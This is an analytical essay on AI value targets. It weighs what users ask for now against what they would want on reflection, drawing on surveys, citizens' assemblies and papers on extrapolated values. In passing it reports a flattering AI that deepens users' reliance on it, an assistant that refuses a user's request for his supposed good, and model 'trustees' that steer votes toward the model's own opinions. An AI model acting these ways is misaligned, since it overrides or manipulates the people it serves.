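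The forum's participants had learned about the subject and heard other views before giving their final opinions, so these opinions are closer to reflective preferences than most survey answers are. But they are opinions about how agents should behave, and people can decide after careful reflection that they want an agent to follow their unreflective instructions. For example, they may want it to order a pizza when told to, without asking about their cholesterol.

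### Verdicts or help with thinking

Cheng and colleagues come closest to testing the conflict between what people want from an assistant now and what they want on reflection. They studied people who use AI as an "oracle", meaning an authority on subjective personal questions. For example, someone who asks whether to leave her husband is asking for a verdict, rather than for things to consider as she makes up her own mind.

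In one study, 52 people donated their chat histories, containing about 140,000 messages. The researchers compared each person's requests with what that person had reported beforehand. Only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most frequent kind of request. Across the group, having the AI decide what to do ranked fourth in the self-reports but first in the messages.

After seeing an analysis of their own AI use, 23 participants said they used AI more than they would ideally like, 25 said about the right amount and 4 said less. Participants also rated how an AI should respond to subjective personal questions, on a scale from telling them what to do to helping them reach their own conclusions.

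| Preferred response to personal questions | Participants |
| --- | --- |
| Mostly telling them what to do | 6 |
| An equal balance | 24 |
| Mostly helping them reach their own conclusion | 22 |

Here we have both the requests and the considered opinions of the same people, and for many participants the two differ. One "felt a little gross" on learning how often they had asked for decisions instead of help. Asked to name one change they would make, 19 participants said they would rely less on the AI in this way, but not all of them planned to reflect more. One hoped to have less self-doubt and "follow my gut instincts".

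The study cannot establish how common such regret is, because people willing to donate years of private messages are unusual and 52 of them are too few for precise estimates. The analysis may also have encouraged disapproval by labeling requests for verdicts "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternatives "Help me work it out myself". Most people would rather see themselves in the more independent description. Even so, only 22 of the 52 leaned toward getting help with their own thinking, while almost half wanted a balance.

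In a separate experiment, 198 people each compared ten pairs of answers. One answer in each pair came from an ordinary model and the other from a version trained to give fewer verdicts. Participants chose the second model's answer 46% of the time when picking the one they preferred, and 53% of the time when they imagined wanting to "reason about the situation yourself and develop your own interpretation".

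Cheng and colleagues see this as a difference between immediate preferences and longer-term goals such as independent reasoning. But the instruction supplied that goal, and participants did not say whether they had it themselves or would want an assistant to pursue it when they had asked for a verdict. The effect is also small, since 47% of choices still went to the ordinary answer even when people imagined wanting to think for themselves. The statistical tests appear to treat each person's ten choices as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. An automatic measure also rated answers lower in quality when models gave fewer verdicts, so some people in the default condition may simply have preferred better answers.

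Other surveys have found similar misgivings but did not cover what the assistant should do about them. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research center's survey of 500 American users of language models, found that half had felt lazy when using the models and a third had felt they were becoming too dependent on them for answers. A user who feels lazy may have a second-order desire to want less help, but she may also think the time saved is worth a little guilt.

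People's requests also depend on how the assistant has behaved. Cheng and colleagues analyzed conversations from the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Oracle requests appeared in 5.4% of users' messages to the flattering AI, 5.5% to the challenging one, and 4.4% to the neutral one. With the flattering AI, the rate also rose over the three weeks. Although the differences are small, an assistant that follows requests may be following habits it helped to create.

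### The missing question

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask the public cleanly whether an assistant should serve a person's immediate request or their long-term goal when the two conflict. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the views of more than 1,000 people worldwide with the company's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, and found that the two largely agreed. This broad agreement does not show how people would resolve the conflict between a request and a long-term goal.

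*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) presents a benchmark for testing AI models, built from 250 scenarios about matters such as health and money. In each, a user has a genuine long-term goal and a strong preference that gets in its way. These conflicts would suit a public survey about which of the two an AI should serve, but the benchmark assumes an answer by assigning the AI the user's long-term goal from the start.

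Such a survey could use similar scenarios. For example, participants could read that the man in bed asks his assistant for more videos, but would prefer to stop if he thought it over. They could then choose whether the assistant should play the videos, play them and remind him of the time, ask whether he is sure, or refuse. Refusing needs to be a separate option because someone may welcome a reminder but object to being refused.

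The survey should also vary how the assistant knows what he would prefer. For example, in one version he tells it on Sunday to stop him after midnight, and in another it infers from his behavior that he would want this, with a stated chance of being wrong. If people supported a refusal only when he had given the instruction himself, they would be defending his right to make rules for himself. An assistant can respect that right without predicting what a wiser version of him would want.

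## Would people accept conclusions of reflection that contradict their own views?

Someone who wants an AI to follow what people would conclude after long thought may be assuming that those conclusions would match her own views. Her approval means more if she still gives it after learning that they don't. In 2022, before publishing their survey about AI assistants, Hobbhahn and colleagues tested this by asking roughly 1,000 Americans how society should settle moral disagreements.

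### Seven ways to settle a disagreement

Participants rated how far they agreed with seven statements about what makes a social policy good. Four were about where the policy comes from: an elected government or other representative body, a team of world-class experts, a debate between well-meaning experts who disagree, or very long thought about the issue. The other three were about whether the policy maximizes happiness, whether most people consent to it, and whether the participant's friends and family agree with it.

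Participants rated every statement in four scenarios.

| Scenario | What participants had to suppose | Average agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No setting | Nothing further | Positive for all seven |
| Wise society | Everyone is far smarter and better educated than anyone today, considers every perspective and wants the best solution | Higher for all seven |
| Wise society disagrees | The same society reaches the opposite of the participant's moral view | Lower, but positive for all seven |
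| Wise society disagrees on abortion | The same society reaches the opposite of the participant's view on abortion | Lower still, but positive for six |

In the last scenario, a woman who thinks abortion is wrong had to suppose that this society had thought about it for a very long time and found it acceptable, while a woman who thinks it acceptable had to suppose that the society had found it wrong. Only the statement about friends and family lost its net approval. Long thought scored about the same when no setting was described as in the wise society. The researchers suggest that people expect long thought to improve values whoever does the thinking.

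The average response can be positive even if a large minority rejects the result, and that minority may include most of the people who care deeply about abortion. Agreeing with some of the statements also commits a person to very little. For example, someone can agree that a good policy makes people happy without agreeing to defer to anyone, and can even deny that the wise society's policy would make people happy.

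Accepting a policy is also easier than accepting a moral conclusion. A Catholic who considers abortion gravely wrong may still think an elected government should make the law on it. She could live under a law she thinks mistaken, as people in democracies often do, without conceding that the wise society knows better.

The researchers mention acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey participants to agree with whatever a statement proposes. It could explain why people approved of nearly everything on the list, including government by experts and government by elected representatives. When participants had to pick a favorite, democracy came first.

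### Convictions that new facts would not change

The survey also asked the same participants about their own moral views on eight subjects, including abortion, eating meat and border controls. More than 80% thought it somewhat or very unlikely that they would change their minds within ten years, and most reported that they had not changed their minds on most of these subjects in the previous ten.

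Many people would keep their views even if important facts turned out differently. For example, most people who saw nothing immoral in early abortion would not change their minds if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. This can be reasonable, since someone whose view depends on a woman's right to control her own body has no reason to abandon it if the fetus is conscious. The researchers chose the facts by asking earlier participants what mattered to them, but one fact per issue cannot cover everyone's reasons. Some people did say they would change their minds about eating meat if animals had humanlike consciousness.

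Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that an AI should follow a procedure for resolving moral conflicts, since people will not agree on the moral views themselves. A person can be sure of her own view and still accept a policy chosen through a fair procedure. But if she doubts that ten years of experience would change her mind, she may also doubt that long thought would. When she agrees that good policy comes from thinking for a very long time, she may be assuming that such thinking would lead other people to agree with her.

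### Expecting to be proved right

Most participants tended to think that the results of each of the seven procedures would be a bit more like their own view. The more strongly they expected this, the more they approved of the procedure. This held for all seven, but the correlations were all below 0.5, so expecting a favorable result accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in approval.

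The real influence of this expectation could be larger. Most participants expected the procedures to favor them, so relatively few could show how someone without that expectation would answer. The abortion scenario is a better test because it told participants that the result went against their view, and approval did fall there. But a participant who is certain that wise people would agree with her may have trouble imagining that they don't, and may answer as if the question were about wise people in general.

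Expecting to be proved right is not necessarily a bias. If a woman believes that abortion is wrong, and that a wise society would usually get moral questions right, she should expect it to conclude that abortion is wrong. Someone who believes the opposite can reason the same way. Both may then support letting the wise society decide, even though at least one of them will be disappointed.

People make similar predictions about ordinary public opinion. *Belief in a Favorable Future* (Rogers et al., 2017) asked 254 Americans for their views on nine subjects, including climate change, President Trump and whether Coke is better than Pepsi, and then asked how other people's views would change. Depending on the subject, between 64% and 91% predicted a shift toward their own side, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Among people who wanted abortions to be easier to get, 91% thought more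 Americans would want this in 20 years. Only 47% of those who wanted abortions to be harder to get predicted the same.

A second study separated this belief from the tendency to overestimate how many people already agree with us. In it, 602 people estimated what share of the survey's participants supported Trump and what share would support him a year later.

| Participants | Estimated support for Trump now | Predicted support in a year |
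| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump supporters | 49% | 57% |
| Trump detractors | 37% | 29% |

The two groups' answers differed by 12 points about the present and 28 points about the future. Participants also estimated a bonus whose size depended on how support for Trump changed, and they could earn an extra dollar for being accurate. The two groups still made different predictions, so they were not just expressing loyalty to their side.

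The belief also appeared outside the United States. In a survey in China, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, 62% of participants expected that in 20 years most of their fellow citizens would share their place on the political spectrum, compared with 33% by chance. The effect was clear everywhere except the Netherlands.

Rogers et al. think people expect others to come to agree with them because they believe they see the world as it is and that others will eventually discover the truth. To test this, they asked 277 people to write a few sentences about phones. Some explained why a sensible person might prefer the operating system they themselves liked, and the rest explained why one might prefer the rival. Later, 85% of the first group predicted that their own system would be the more popular one in five years, compared with 70% of the second. The difference may have arisen only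 because arguing for the other side made people less confident in their own choice. If the explanation Rogers et al. propose also holds for moral questions, people should be especially likely to expect agreement on the views they regard as plain fact.

These predictions are about what the public will think, which may differ from what people would think after careful reflection. The 47% of abortion opponents who expected public opinion to move against them may have thought that the country was getting worse, and that a wiser public would agree with them. The results of Rogers et al. therefore make the 2022 finding more believable, although they measured something different.

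Expecting to win may also make people less watchful. In a field experiment, Rogers et al. sent fundraising emails to 660,542 addresses on a Democratic list. Half of the emails reported a poll showing the party's candidate for governor of Florida narrowly ahead, and half reported one showing him narrowly behind. Of the recipients told he was behind, 196 donated, compared with 145 of those told he was ahead. Very few people donated in either case, and a lead in the polls differs from a belief that others will come to agree. Still, the result fits the idea that people put less effort into causes they expect to win. Someone who assumes that reflection will favor her views may likewise approve of a procedure without examining it closely.

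### Wise humans and wise machines

In a follow-up survey published in October 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tried to make the approval disappear. It persisted after simple changes of wording, such as reversing the order of the answers or asking how good the resulting policy would be. Reminding participants to answer truthfully also made no real difference, which suggests that they were not just giving the socially acceptable answer.

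Approval did fall when the decision-makers had moral or political views different from participants' own, and when the question reminded participants that people have flaws. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that people judge a procedure partly by who runs it and what it produces. This makes the abortion scenario harder to interpret. A society that reaches the opposite conclusion about abortion evidently has different moral views, so participants may have rated it lower because of the views of the people running it as well as because of the result.

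Approval changed most when AIs made the decisions. The researchers kept most of the description of the wise society but told participants that "all decision makers are artificial intelligences". These "benevolent AIs" were described as smarter than the smartest people, considering every perspective and intending to find the best solution. Approval was much lower than for the human decision makers, even though participants had not been told that the AIs would reach an unwelcome conclusion.

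Hobbhahn and Landgrebe think participants trust human decision-makers much more than AIs. That is probably part of the explanation, but humans also make no decisions in the new scenario. A participant reading about a wise human society could imagine her descendants governing themselves, whereas in the AI version even an elected government would presumably consist of AIs. She might believe that the AIs would decide well and still object to humans deciding nothing. A scenario in which AIs do the long thinking and an elected human parliament votes on their conclusions would help separate these reasons.

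The result seems to conflict with Hobbhahn and colleagues' 2023 survey, in which the most popular instructions told an AI to work out for itself which action would have the best societal outcome. *Aligned with who?* notes this tension and suggests that the difference may have arisen because the follow-up described a world in which all decision-makers are AIs, or that it could be noise. Noise is unlikely to have produced such a large drop.

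Another explanation is that the 2023 survey only let participants choose how to instruct an AI, and never let them choose human decision-makers. Someone who would rather have no AI government advisor could still prefer one that aims at good outcomes to one that does whatever its maker wants. People also usually expect to be able to ignore an advisor, so they can want humans to be in charge and still want an AI advisor to aim at what is best.

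Neither survey asked about an AI that had reflected and reached the opposite of the participant's view. Approval fell when AIs made the decisions, and also when the conclusion was unwelcome, so the combination would probably be less popular than either alone. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe argue that AIs should derive their values in the ways humans do, and that the public should learn how advanced AIs make decisions. Both might increase trust, but the survey did not test them.

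### Losing to a citizens' assembly

Survey participants lose nothing by responding generously to an imaginary society, so citizens' assemblies are a more realistic case. In an assembly, ordinary people, usually chosen at random, hear from experts, discuss an issue and vote on it. Everyone else then learns what people like them concluded after giving the issue more thought than most people ever do.

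Garry, Pow and colleagues (2021), in *The Perception of the Legitimacy of Citizens’ Assemblies in Deeply Divided Places?*, studied Northern Ireland, where nationalist and unionist parties had argued for years over a law to protect the Irish language. They asked a representative sample of 2,015 people whether they supported such a law, then asked them to imagine a decision that went against their view. Different participants read that the decision came from a citizens’ assembly, a referendum, a new election, talks between the parties or direct rule by the British government. The table shows the percentage who would accept the decision.

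| Who or what decided | Moderate or no nationalist or unionist views | Strong nationalist or unionist views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens' assembly | 82 | 42 |
| Referendum | 94 | 92 |
| New election | 79 | 53 |
| Party talks chaired by the British government | 81 | 52 |
| Direct rule | 81 | 39 |

Overall, 75% of participants would accept the assembly's decision, in the weak sense that they rejected the statement that they would find it "impossible to accept". Among people with strong views, only 42% would accept it even in this sense. That group was about 55 people, or about a fifth of the sample, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

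Almost everyone would accept a referendum, however strong their views. Garry and colleagues suggest that this may be because every voter can take part in one, while an assembly leaves nearly everyone out. Nationalists also hope that a referendum will one day unite Ireland, and many unionists had seen one take the United Kingdom out of the European Union, so both sides had reasons to respect the method. In a separate survey, 61% of the public wanted assemblies to make recommendations to politicians, and 23% wanted them to make the final decision.

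Unlike this experiment, *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) compared a decision made after an assembly with the same decision made without one. Its 1,309 participants in the Republic of Ireland said whether they wanted a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, and then read that the country had decided against their wishes. Some also read that an assembly had first considered the matter and recommended either what they wanted or the opposite.

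Participants were slightly more willing to accept the defeat, by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10, if an assembly of citizens had thought the question through and recommended that result. If the assembly had taken their side and been overruled, their acceptance was no higher than with no assembly. Holding a referendum instead of a parliamentary vote raised acceptance by about twice as much (1.2 points).

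The benefit of an assembly came mainly from people who distrusted politicians, and it was no weaker among those with strong opinions about basic income. This is compatible with the results from Northern Ireland, because an assembly can move people with strong views as far as it moves others, even if they start out much less willing to accept a decision. But few people build their identity around basic income, and an assembly might do less to reconcile people to losing on a subject that matters to them the way the Irish language does to nationalists and unionists.

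### Acceptance after real assemblies

In 2022, Luxembourg's government convened a real assembly of 100 randomly selected people who lived or worked in the country. They discussed climate policy over five weekends and made 56 recommendations, many of them stricter than existing policy. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2025), in *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, asked 1,777 residents about five of the recommendations, including lower speed limits, fewer farm animals and higher taxes on fossil fuels. On a scale from 0 to 10, residents rated the acceptability of putting these five into effect at 4.0 on average, and their agreement with the proposals themselves was about as low.

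Acceptance depended mostly on whether people agreed with the proposals, rising by 0.88 points for each additional point of agreement. Some of this link is built into the survey, since agreeing with a speed limit is nearly the same as finding it acceptable. Thinking climate assemblies are fair made no clear difference overall. But among residents who disliked the proposals, those with a better opinion of assemblies were more willing to see the proposals carried out. Paulis and colleagues take this as a sign that assemblies can win over some opponents. However, easygoing people may both think well of assemblies and put up with policies they dislike, which would produce the same pattern without any persuasion.

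People who take part in an assembly seem to accept losing more easily. In *Losers' Consent in a Deliberative Assembly*, Blais, Daoust and colleagues brought about 100 residents of Longueuil, Quebec, together for a weekend to vote on four changes to local elections, such as internet voting and compulsory voting. Of the 101 who completed the final survey, 59 had been in the minority at least once. Those 59 were as satisfied with how the assembly had gone as those who had always been in the majority, and only two people said they were not very satisfied.

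This is encouraging, but people can be satisfied with a well-run weekend without agreeing with its decisions. The votes also had no force, most people do not feel strongly about the subjects, and the participants were unusually interested in politics. Billen and Bernhard-Rump, in *Pluralistic Discussions, Graceful Losers?*, report a harder test, in which 1,552 people in Germany discussed either euthanasia or the sale of alcohol for ten days in a simulated online assembly and then voted. Losers accepted the decision less than winners did, but the gap was smaller among people who thought the discussion had included a variety of views. One version of the platform used AI to suggest replying to people with opposing views, which tended to make discussions seem more varied, though the effects were modest.

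Pilet et al. (2023) found that assemblies can appeal to citizens who have lost interest in politics, but only if those citizens expect a favorable outcome. As with the seven procedures in the 2022 survey, some support for deliberation may come from people who think they will get their way.

In most of these studies, people lost only once. *Effect of Accumulated Losses on Perceptions of Legitimacy* reports an experiment in which 2,146 people in Ireland imagined winning or losing up to three referendums. With each additional loss, they became less willing to accept the decision and thought the process less legitimate. After three losses, they also thought worse of the political system as a whole. In Longueuil, by contrast, satisfaction did not clearly fall with the number of defeats, but only seven people there had lost three times, and they had spent the weekend arguing their side. Someone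 who is repeatedly told that reflection contradicts her views, and who took no part in that reflection, is more like the Irish participants.

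## Do these attitudes justify giving an AI idealized values as its target?

Public attitudes could support building an AI around idealized values in three ways. People might recognize such values as their own, in which case the AI would not be imposing anything on them. Their approval might help make a reflection procedure legitimate. And if rival groups approve of the same procedure, they might have less reason to fight over whose values a powerful AI receives. Each argument draws a conclusion about what designers should do from what people believe, so each also needs a normative premise, which surveys cannot establish.

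### Would people recognize idealized values as their own?

The argument from recognition starts with the good true self effect. If extrapolation works, a woman's idealized values will be morally better than her present ones, so she should see them as closer to who she really is. An AI that acts on them would then be serving her, much as a friend does by reminding her of a promise she made.

A person may not see her idealized values as better than her current ones. Readers of Omar's story learn exactly how he changed, and almost all of them already approve of the change. Someone who learns her idealized values has to judge them by the values she has now. Suppose she gives a little to charity and feels guilty about not giving more. If her idealized self gives away a tenth of her income, she will probably think this is the person she always meant to be. If her idealized self has concluded that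 charity does more harm than good, she is more likely to think that the reflection went wrong. The effect therefore predicts that she will recognize idealized values as her own mainly where they match what she already approves of, and an AI could find out about those cases by asking her.

Observers also picture different improved selves. Liberals and conservatives attribute different changes to the true self, so a liberal who hears that an AI will serve everyone's better self may imagine a more liberal population, while a conservative may imagine a more conservative one. These pictures overlap in some places, since hardly anyone's idea of a better self includes cruelty to children, but designers can forbid an AI to help with cruelty without extrapolating anyone's values. They need extrapolation for questions on which people's present values conflict or give no answer, and the pictures are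 least likely to overlap on those questions.

*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports a small study in which an AI inferred 20 people's personal values from their conversations and described those values to them. Thirteen participants left convinced that AI can understand human values. One participant wondered whether the AI had found their real beliefs rather than wishes. This is the kind of recognition the argument depends on, but it also raised the worry that an AI could talk people into positions they do not hold. If a persuasive description can produce a feeling of recognition, that feeling is a poor safeguard.

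### Why defer to an idealized self?

Recognition would matter less if people had some other reason to defer to their idealized selves. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines a view that seems to offer one. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person because she would value it after some process of idealization. The view explains how people can be wrong about what matters to them. In one example, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot built by aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about it in the same way.

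Alfred's case is easy because only his beliefs need correcting. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Harriet wants a co-worker to fail and wishes she did not want that. An idealization that removes her spite gives priority to her second-order desire. But Carlsmith asks why a desire should have more authority just because it is about another desire.

Full information makes the problem worse. Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light moving among tiny mirror-like machines. The being explains that this is something like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that filling the world with happy puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake. Carlsmith cannot follow the being's reasons. He would agree with them if he went through the process that produced the being, but he would also agree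 with whatever successful brainwashing taught him.

So someone has to decide which processes count, and Carlsmith finds each way of doing this unsatisfactory. Designers could choose a process without consulting the person, but "full information" does not specify the order in which she learns things, which may affect what she ends up valuing. They could use the process she favors now, but she may be torn between several, or favor one that would trap her in false beliefs. Or they could use the process her idealized self would favor, but that is circular, and almost any process would pass, because someone brainwashed into valuing paperclips can endorse the brainwashing afterward.

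An advocate of idealized values can hope that many reasonable ways of idealizing someone's values lead to similar conclusions, or at least agree on some points. Carlsmith doubts that many plausible idealized versions of himself would devote their lives to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. He thinks it can be sensible to defer to idealized selves, especially ones he can still understand, but only as advisers he chooses to trust. When a friend worried that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, Carlsmith thought the friend could reject that self.

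If this is right, a person's decision to accept an idealized self's values is part of what makes them her own. An AI that acts on a prediction of those values before she has considered them takes that decision away from her. An advocate of idealized targets might answer that some decisions are too urgent or too complicated for anyone to consider properly, and that sticking with present values is also a choice made in ignorance. That is a good reason to let an AI act on a prediction in an emergency, but a much weaker reason to make such predictions its target everywhere.

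### Does approval make a procedure legitimate?

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* suggests a better use for public attitudes. People disagree deeply about morality, so Gabriel thinks designers should look for fair principles that people can still endorse on reflection, rather than try to identify the one true morality. He considers several ways to find them. Designers could look for principles that different moral traditions already support for their own reasons, such as human rights. They could ask what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society. Or they could combine people's views with methods like those used in voting.

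A reflection procedure might seem to fit this role well. The argument would be that an AI's target needs endorsement from people who disagree with each other, and that a target based on very long reflection has some of that endorsement, because people who disagree about abortion still tend to approve of policies based on such reflection.

Approving of long thought does not mean approving of an AI's prediction of where it would lead, and approval in the 2022 follow-up survey fell sharply when AIs made the decisions. People also need some idea of what they are endorsing. They would know roughly what to expect from an AI that must respect human rights, but very little about what to expect from one that must do what they would conclude after a thousand years of thought.

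People may not want their own idealized conclusions to count. The most popular instructions in the 2023 survey told the AI to aim at the best outcome for society. A landlord might suspect that he would still be greedy after a thousand years of thought. He could want an AI to do what is best for his town and, for that reason, not want it to serve his extrapolated preferences. An advocate of serving idealized preferences could reply that most people's idealized selves would also want what is best, so the two targets coincide. If they do, extrapolation is only a method for finding out what is best, and the landlord should want the AI to use another method wherever one works better.

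Finally, approval does not make a target right. A large majority could endorse a procedure that leads to terrible conclusions. This objection does not defeat the legitimacy argument, which is only that public approval helps give a procedure authority. A town council can have the authority to make a parking rule that turns out to be foolish, and public approval is part of what gives it that authority. But anyone who relies on this reply cannot also use the procedure's popularity as evidence that it will find good values.

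### Two voters and one verdict

Suppose Elena wants her country to admit more immigrants and Walter wants it to admit fewer. In a survey, both agree that immigration policy should follow what the country's people would conclude if they knew all the facts and thought for a very long time. Each is 80% sure that this conclusion would favor their own side.

These forecasts cannot both be right, because the chances they give to "more" and "fewer" add up to 160%. Suppose each person values a win at 10 points, a loss at −15 and the usual bargaining in parliament at 0. Each then expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 points from the procedure and approves of it. If both thought the two results equally likely, each would expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5 points and reject it. Economists call this spurious unanimity, because the two approvals recorded in the survey depend on contradictory beliefs.

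The AI now reports that the people, after long thought, would admit more immigrants. Walter might change his mind, or he might go along with the policy as he would after a lost election. He might also say that the AI has made a mistake, or that the people it describes are no longer anything like his fellow citizens. His survey answer does not commit him to any of these responses. When he gave it, he did not know what the AI would report, had not agreed to be bound by it and had no way to withdraw.

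Elena could object that agreeing to a procedure always means accepting results one cannot foresee, and that a voter who loses cannot complain that he never chose the winner. But in an election Walter can vote, officials can recount the ballots, and he can try to reverse the result a few years later. No one can check the AI's verdict this way, because the long reflection it describes never happened. Elena's own commitment to the procedure is also untested, and she might feel differently if its next verdict were a ban on abortion.

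Designers could bring approval closer to consent by showing people possible verdicts, including ones they would hate, before asking whether they accept the procedure. They could also let people appeal and make early decisions easy to undo. Each measure gives more power to people as they are now, so a procedure with all of them would be much less ambitious than full idealization.

### Mirroring voters or judging for them

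Walter's suspicion that the AI has made a mistake would be reasonable. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared two ways for an AI to represent a voter. In political theory, a delegate does what constituents want, and a trustee uses his own judgment about what is good for them. The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four models then voted on behalf of these people, either as delegates, by predicting how each person would vote, or as trustees, by estimating how each would fare under a yes or a no vote.

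In one version of the trustee, the model scored each option from 0 to 100 for six consecutive five-year periods. The total for an option was

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

where u₀ is the score for the first period and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The trustee voted for the option with the higher total. Suppose a voter would score 30 in the first period and 60 in every later one if a carbon limit passes, and 50 throughout if it fails. When the future counts fully (α = 1), the limit wins by 330 to 300. When each period counts half as much as the one before (α = 0.5), it loses by about 98 to 88. Another version simply weighted one short-term score against one long-term score.

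Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own position, without reference to any voter. The table shows how often the votes matched that position on contested issues such as immigration and health care.

| Imaginary voters | Delegate | Trustee that favors the long term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
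| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On average, support for more immigration rose from 59% under the delegate to 92% under the trustee. On subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, the trustee was usually closer to the experts than the delegate was. Among Republicans, agreement with expert consensus rose from 68% to 87%. But GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, was unreliable. On tariffs, its trustee agreed with the experts only 3% of the time, compared with 64% for its delegate.

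Fulay and colleagues interpret the shift on contested issues as bias, since each model's votes moved toward its own opinions. Bias is likely, but the experiment cannot prove it. Low-income voters might gain from a guaranteed pension or public housing, and voting for their benefit would also bring the trustee's votes closer to those of a model that supports these policies. Because the voters were imaginary, nobody could check what was good for them. The models are also much weaker than today's, and estimating someone's welfare differs from predicting what she would conclude after long thought.

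Even so, the results show how an extrapolation could mislead its designers. The gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank from 73 percentage points to 24. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree, so a result like this would look like permission to act. The gap might have shrunk because people with opposed politics want the same things once someone takes the long view, or because one model attributed its own opinions to all of them. Walter would want to know which explanation is right, but he could not determine that from the vote totals.

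### Would a shared procedure prevent a fight?

Yudkowsky argues for coherent extrapolated volition partly as a way to avoid conflict. If a group fears that its rivals will build their values into a powerful AI, it has a motive to build one first or to sabotage theirs. A procedure that treats everyone's values alike would remove much of that motive if people accepted it. Surveys in which people approve of reflection despite their moral disagreements suggest that they might accept it.

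Elena and Walter show why the peace might not last. Both support the procedure because they expect to win, so they don't fight before the verdict. The loser then has a new grievance and perhaps less power to act on it.

The conflict could also start earlier, with rival groups fighting over how to set up the procedure as they now fight over policies. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that idealized preferences depend on judgments from outside the preferences, such as what counts as "full information". Designers would also have to decide whether to include children or future generations, and how much weight to give to a strongly held wish.

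An advocate might answer that people argue more fairly about the extrapolation's settings, because they can't easily tell which ones favor their own side. That holds only while nobody can test the settings. A party with a capable AI could run the extrapolation under every proposed setting, see which one produced the verdict it wanted, and then defend that setting on principle.

The alternatives could still be worse. People have an even less favorable view of an AI that follows its maker's wishes, and a flawed procedure that takes everyone into account would probably provoke less resistance than one faction's beliefs. But dividing power, protecting minorities or leaving many decisions to local communities can also limit conflict, and none of these arrangements requires predicting what Walter would think in a thousand years.

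### Agreeing on how an assistant should behave

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues for abandoning the search for the right preferences, because people construct preferences from reasons and values, often while making a decision, and because preferences change and conflict across situations. A person may also believe that some of her values can't be traded off against each other, so there may be no single ranking of her options for an AI to discover. Correcting her preferences for ignorance or haste does not solve these problems.

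Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that each AI system follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant. A doctor can treat a patient well without knowing how he would rank every possible life. Similarly, Elena and Walter can disagree about immigration and still agree that an assistant should describe a bill accurately to both of them.

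This makes better use of public attitudes. Respondents can say fairly reliably whether they want an assistant to tell the truth or ask before spending money, because they can picture the result. Their answers can inform a negotiation but do not replace one.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also provides evidence that people judge an AI differently depending on its role. People who want advice care particularly about whether an AI reasons as they do. But people may refuse to let an AI act for them even if it shares their reasoning or makes the same decisions. This counts against the idea that an AI earns permission to act by predicting a person's values correctly.

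People can still disagree about what a role requires, such as whether a good assistant warns its user about gambling or minds its own business, and the powerful may dominate any negotiation over the standards. Slaveholding societies had well-established standards for many roles, and whether such standards are just is the kind of question that idealization was supposed to answer. The proposal also suits a world with many AI systems doing limited jobs better than one in which a single system has enormous power and no established role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is better to aim for many systems under many standards, but designers may not get to choose which of these worlds they face.

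### Judging an AI by what users endorse afterward

Another way to avoid predicting an idealized self is to wait and ask the actual one. *Constructive Alignment* proposes several limits on how an AI may affect a person over time, including a requirement of reflective endorsement. It represents everything that happens over a period, including changes in what the person wants, as a path, τ. At the end of the period, her preferences are θ_T. The AI's behavior is acceptable only if

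D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how dissatisfied she is with the path when she looks back, and ε is the largest amount of dissatisfaction the designers allow. Unlike a thousand years of imaginary thought, this is something researchers can measure, at least roughly.

But the AI helps to produce θ_T. Suppose the man who scrolls at midnight rates his wish to read at 60 out of 100, and it would stay at 60 without the video app. Each month of scrolling lowers it by 2 points. After a year it is 36, and he has stopped missing his novels and doesn't regret his evenings. The app passes the test because it has weakened the wish it frustrated. This is an example of Carlsmith's problem of cheap self-ratification in an ordinary product.

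*Constructive Alignment* therefore adds a limit on influence. Designers compare the person's preferences with those she would have developed under some baseline, such as little or no intervention by the AI. They cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. In the example, the monthly gaps grow from 2 to 24 points and add up to 156. With a 10-point cap on the monthly gap, the app would break the rule in the sixth month. As written, this cap limits only the size of the gap, so it would allow an overnight drop of 10 points, although the paper presents it as a limit on the speed of change. A separate rule forbids the AI from making the person's factual errors worse.

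The video app would exceed these limits, but so might an honest tutor who gives a bored student a love of mathematics. The paper proposes a different baseline for education, such as the influence of a human tutor, and acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention does not suit cases such as addiction. But to choose a baseline, designers must already have a view about which influences are good. They cannot get that view from reflective endorsement, because they need it to decide which endorsements to trust.

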